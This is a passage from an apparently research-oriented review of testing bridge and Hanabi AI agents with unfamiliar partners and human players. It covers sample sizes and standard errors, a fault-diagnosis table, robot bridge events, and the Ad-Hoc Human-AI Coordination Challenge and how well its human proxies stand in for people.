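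Programs can easily play this many deals, but tournaments rarely have them do so. The World Bridge Federation's *22nd World Computer-Bridge Championship* (2018) describes a 32-board round robin followed by a 64-board knockout. With a spread of 5 IMPs a deal, luck alone gives the margin of a 64-board match a standard error of 40 IMPs. A program that was better by half an IMP a deal would win by 32 IMPs on average, but would lose about one match in five.

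### A test with one human expert

The expert who partnered Lockhart and colleagues' compatible agent was one of the paper's authors. The expert played each of 32 deals eight times, once in each of the four seats with the agent as partner and once in each with WBridge5 as partner. The opponents were always WBridge5. The order was random, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was the partner, though the partner's bidding may have revealed it. The expert was told to ignore anything learned from earlier plays of a deal and to repeat the same call in an identical situation.

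The expert scored 0.97 IMPs a deal more with the agent than with the other program, with a standard error of 0.76. The result is promising, but if the two programs were equally good partners, a test of this size would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. The range within two standard errors runs from about −0.5 to +2.5 IMPs. The 256 auctions came from only 32 sets of cards, so they provide less evidence than 256 independent deals would.

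A standard error of 0.76 over 32 deals implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 per deal. If the true advantage were 0.97, it would take about 79 deals for the advantage to equal two standard errors. If it were closer to 0.28, which the same network gained as WBridge5's partner, the expert would have to play about 940 deals eight times each, or about 7,500 auctions in total.

More deals would not fix the other weakness, that the standard error says nothing about how other people would do. Suppose that the agent's benefit varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 IMPs. The standard error for people in general is then

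√(0.5²/people + 5²/deals)

Having 25 people play 100 deals each, instead of one expert playing all 2,500, would reduce the standard error from 0.51 to 0.14.

Studies with many participants can also depend heavily on a few of them. Fukushima and colleagues analysed the older Hanabi experiment, in which two of the 228 participants supplied 53 per cent of the plays and the median participant played two games. They therefore also report results that weight every participant equally, which reduces the average convention gap with AI partners from 16.4 points to 14.6.

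### Tracing a failure to its cause

A score below expectations doesn't identify the faulty part of the agent, but the pattern across conditions often narrows it down.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good self-play, poor cross-play | Private conventions from training | List the hands on which each agent makes a given call |
| Good cross-play between runs, poor results with people | The runs share conventions that people don't use | Add partners trained on human games |
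| New deals cause no loss, new systems do | Too few systems in training | Add systems and hold out a different one |
| A loss to an unfamiliar system vanishes when the agent gets the card | The agent can use a description but can't work out the system from calls | See whether the loss shrinks over a long match |
| The card makes no difference | The agent ignores it, or has no suitable defence | Give the agent a false card and see whether its bidding changes |
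| The card helps with a copy but not with a stranger | Partner doesn't know the defence | Give partner the card and the defence |
| The card makes results worse | An inaccurate card, or too literal a reading of it | Compare the card with hands the opponents held |
| The margin shrinks when opponents get the agent's card | The agent was winning by confusion | Use the margin with full disclosure |
| Search helps with copies but not with strangers | A wrong model of partner | Search with the partner's actual policy, if available |

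Several faults can produce the same symptom, and replacing one part of the agent with a perfect version helps to tell them apart. If the opponents are programs, the tester can let the agent use their real policies when it infers their cards. If the loss disappears, the problem was the agent's model of the opponents. If the loss remains, the agent probably understood the calls but chose poor replies.

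### What existing bridge tests leave out

The Bridge Bidding Analyser, a program for comparing bidding systems, partly matches this design. Two teams of four bots, each team with its own system, bid at least 50,000 random deals. All the bots have the same skill, so any difference in results should come from the systems. Random deals matter because a convention, like the strong club described earlier, also affects hands where it isn't used.

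However, every bot perfectly understands all the systems in use. This makes the comparison fair to unusual systems, but it doesn't test how bots handle unfamiliar ones. A tester could test that too by rerunning the match with bots that interpret every call by their own system. The drop in their score would show how much bots gain from understanding their opponents' calls.

The program's stated accuracy also needs checking. It gives an error of 0.04 IMPs a deal for 20,000 deals, which is close to the 0.035 that a spread of 5 implies. For 50,000 deals it gives 0.006, but two and a half times as many deals should reduce the error only by a factor of about 1.6, to roughly 0.025.

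In the computer championships, programs face opponents that use different systems, which the developers disclose in advance. But each entry in 2018 was a team of four identical bots, so no program had an unfamiliar partner. According to *More About the Bots*, a guide to the robots in an unofficial 2024 championship, the last official event before the pandemic was in 2019. The 2024 field included Ben, one of the first neural-network programs to enter such an event. It had done well in trials against GIB but failed to beat Q-Plus or WBridge5. The guide also says that the free version of WBridge5 is about 0.2 IMPs a board weaker than the one its author enters in championships. A researcher would need 2,500 deals to detect that difference, and some research papers report smaller ones.

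The large robot bridge events of 2026 tested how well people learn the habits of robots that stay the same, rather than how well robots adapt to people. *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual* (Jessy, 2026) reports that 2,066 players took part in that event in February. The winner said that success required "strategies that work specifically against robots", in both bidding and play, and that these had let him compete with players who were far better than him in human games. The Australian Bridge Federation's *2nd eBridge Cup* announced a similar contest, in which people play individually with and against robots, with finals in August.

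Bridge Base Online (BBO) has also had robots replay tournaments that people had already played. Among five robots, Argine came first in four of the seven events and Advanced GIB in the other three. Two of the seven events had no bidding. Results can vary even between sessions of the same event. In BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans*, the robot Big Ben rose from 254th of 678 in one session to 132nd of 644 in the next, with 320 boards in each.

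### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The best-developed test of play with human-like strangers is in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues built their challenge around four human proxies, which are agents trained to play like people, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The proxies are the clones mentioned earlier, refined through self-play. To keep the proxies from drifting away from human habits, training minimized

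(1 − λ) L<sub>self-play</sub> + λ D(clone, proxy)

where L<sub>self-play</sub> is the usual self-play loss, D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's, and λ sets the balance. The improvement was essential with three players, where the clones scored zero in 66 and 76 per cent of their games with copies of themselves. The proxies did so in less than 0.4 per cent.

Entrants may train on 3,079 published games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games, so nobody can repeatedly tune an agent to these partners. Bridge researchers could protect their held-out systems in the same way. In an optional second part, agents predict human moves in unseen games.

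| Method | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
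| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The DeepSeek-R1 figures come from 100 games. Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play have almost the same two-player mean, but Other-Play's median is three points higher. Other-Play evidently does well in most games but fails completely in many others, which would matter to anyone choosing a partner.

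Much of the difficulty comes from the limit on data. A best response to a clone trained on all the games averaged 22.59 with the two-player proxies, compared with 19.41 for the version in the table, which used only the published games. Predicting people's moves is also a different skill from playing with them. The simple clone had the lowest two-player prediction loss of any entrant, at 0.86, but the worst score, while the best response had a loss of 10.82 and the second-best score.

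Of the factors in the bridge design, the challenge varies neither disclosure nor the partner's system, and Hanabi has no opponents. All the human games follow the H-Group conventions, which anyone can read. Fukushima and Puphal found a convention gap of 22.1 points even for pairs on hanab.live who had hardly played together, so strangers there evidently already share much of a system. An entrant therefore plays with an unfamiliar partner who uses a system the entrant could have studied.

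Ramesh and colleagues later compared language models' Hanabi scores with those in a large set of human games. This comparison doesn't show whether the models can play with people.

### Whether proxies can stand in for people

Dizdarević and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that their proxies play like people. The proxies score well with the original clones. The two-player proxies predict 63 per cent of human moves exactly, three and eight percentage points below the clones they came from. The proxies are also similar to people in how often they give hints and how much information they have about the cards they play.

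That last measure counts whether the player knows a card's colour and number, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human two-player games average 0.44 and the proxies 0.43 and 0.44. But the measure could hardly detect the loss of a rare convention such as the finesse. By Fukushima and Puphal's count, cards that no hint had touched make up 1.7 per cent of plays in the published two-player games. If a proxy replaced all of them with cards of known colour, its average would rise by only

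0.017 × 0.5 ≈ 0.009

Fukushima and Puphal's clones lost such conventions, as described earlier. The proxies learned from far more games and may have kept them, but these averages don't show whether they did.

The published games also leave out failures. Every two-player game scored at least 13 and none ended on a third mistake, so the average score is over 23, compared with 18.52 in Fukushima and Puphal's broader sample. An agent that learns only from these games will see few examples of people recovering after a partner misunderstands a hint. The proxies can respond to a partner's earlier moves in the same game, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to allow for unfamiliar conventions. That seems optimistic, because the proxies learned from players who nearly all share one set of conventions. Unlike a person, the proxies also don't learn from one game to the next.

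Proxies are useful for rejecting bad agents. If an agent scores 2 with a reasonable imitation of people, there is no need to test it with real people. Proxies are less reliable for choosing between good agents, because a small difference may depend on habits that the proxies lack. They also become misleading if the agent trains against them, as happened when Lockhart and colleagues' agents learned to beat an imitation of WBridge5 but not the program itself.

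Having people play with several of the agents in the table would directly test whether the scores fall in the same order. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with people to future work. Researchers could also ask players which agent they would play with again, which may not be the one with the highest score. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 Hanabi study in which people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although the two scored about the same.
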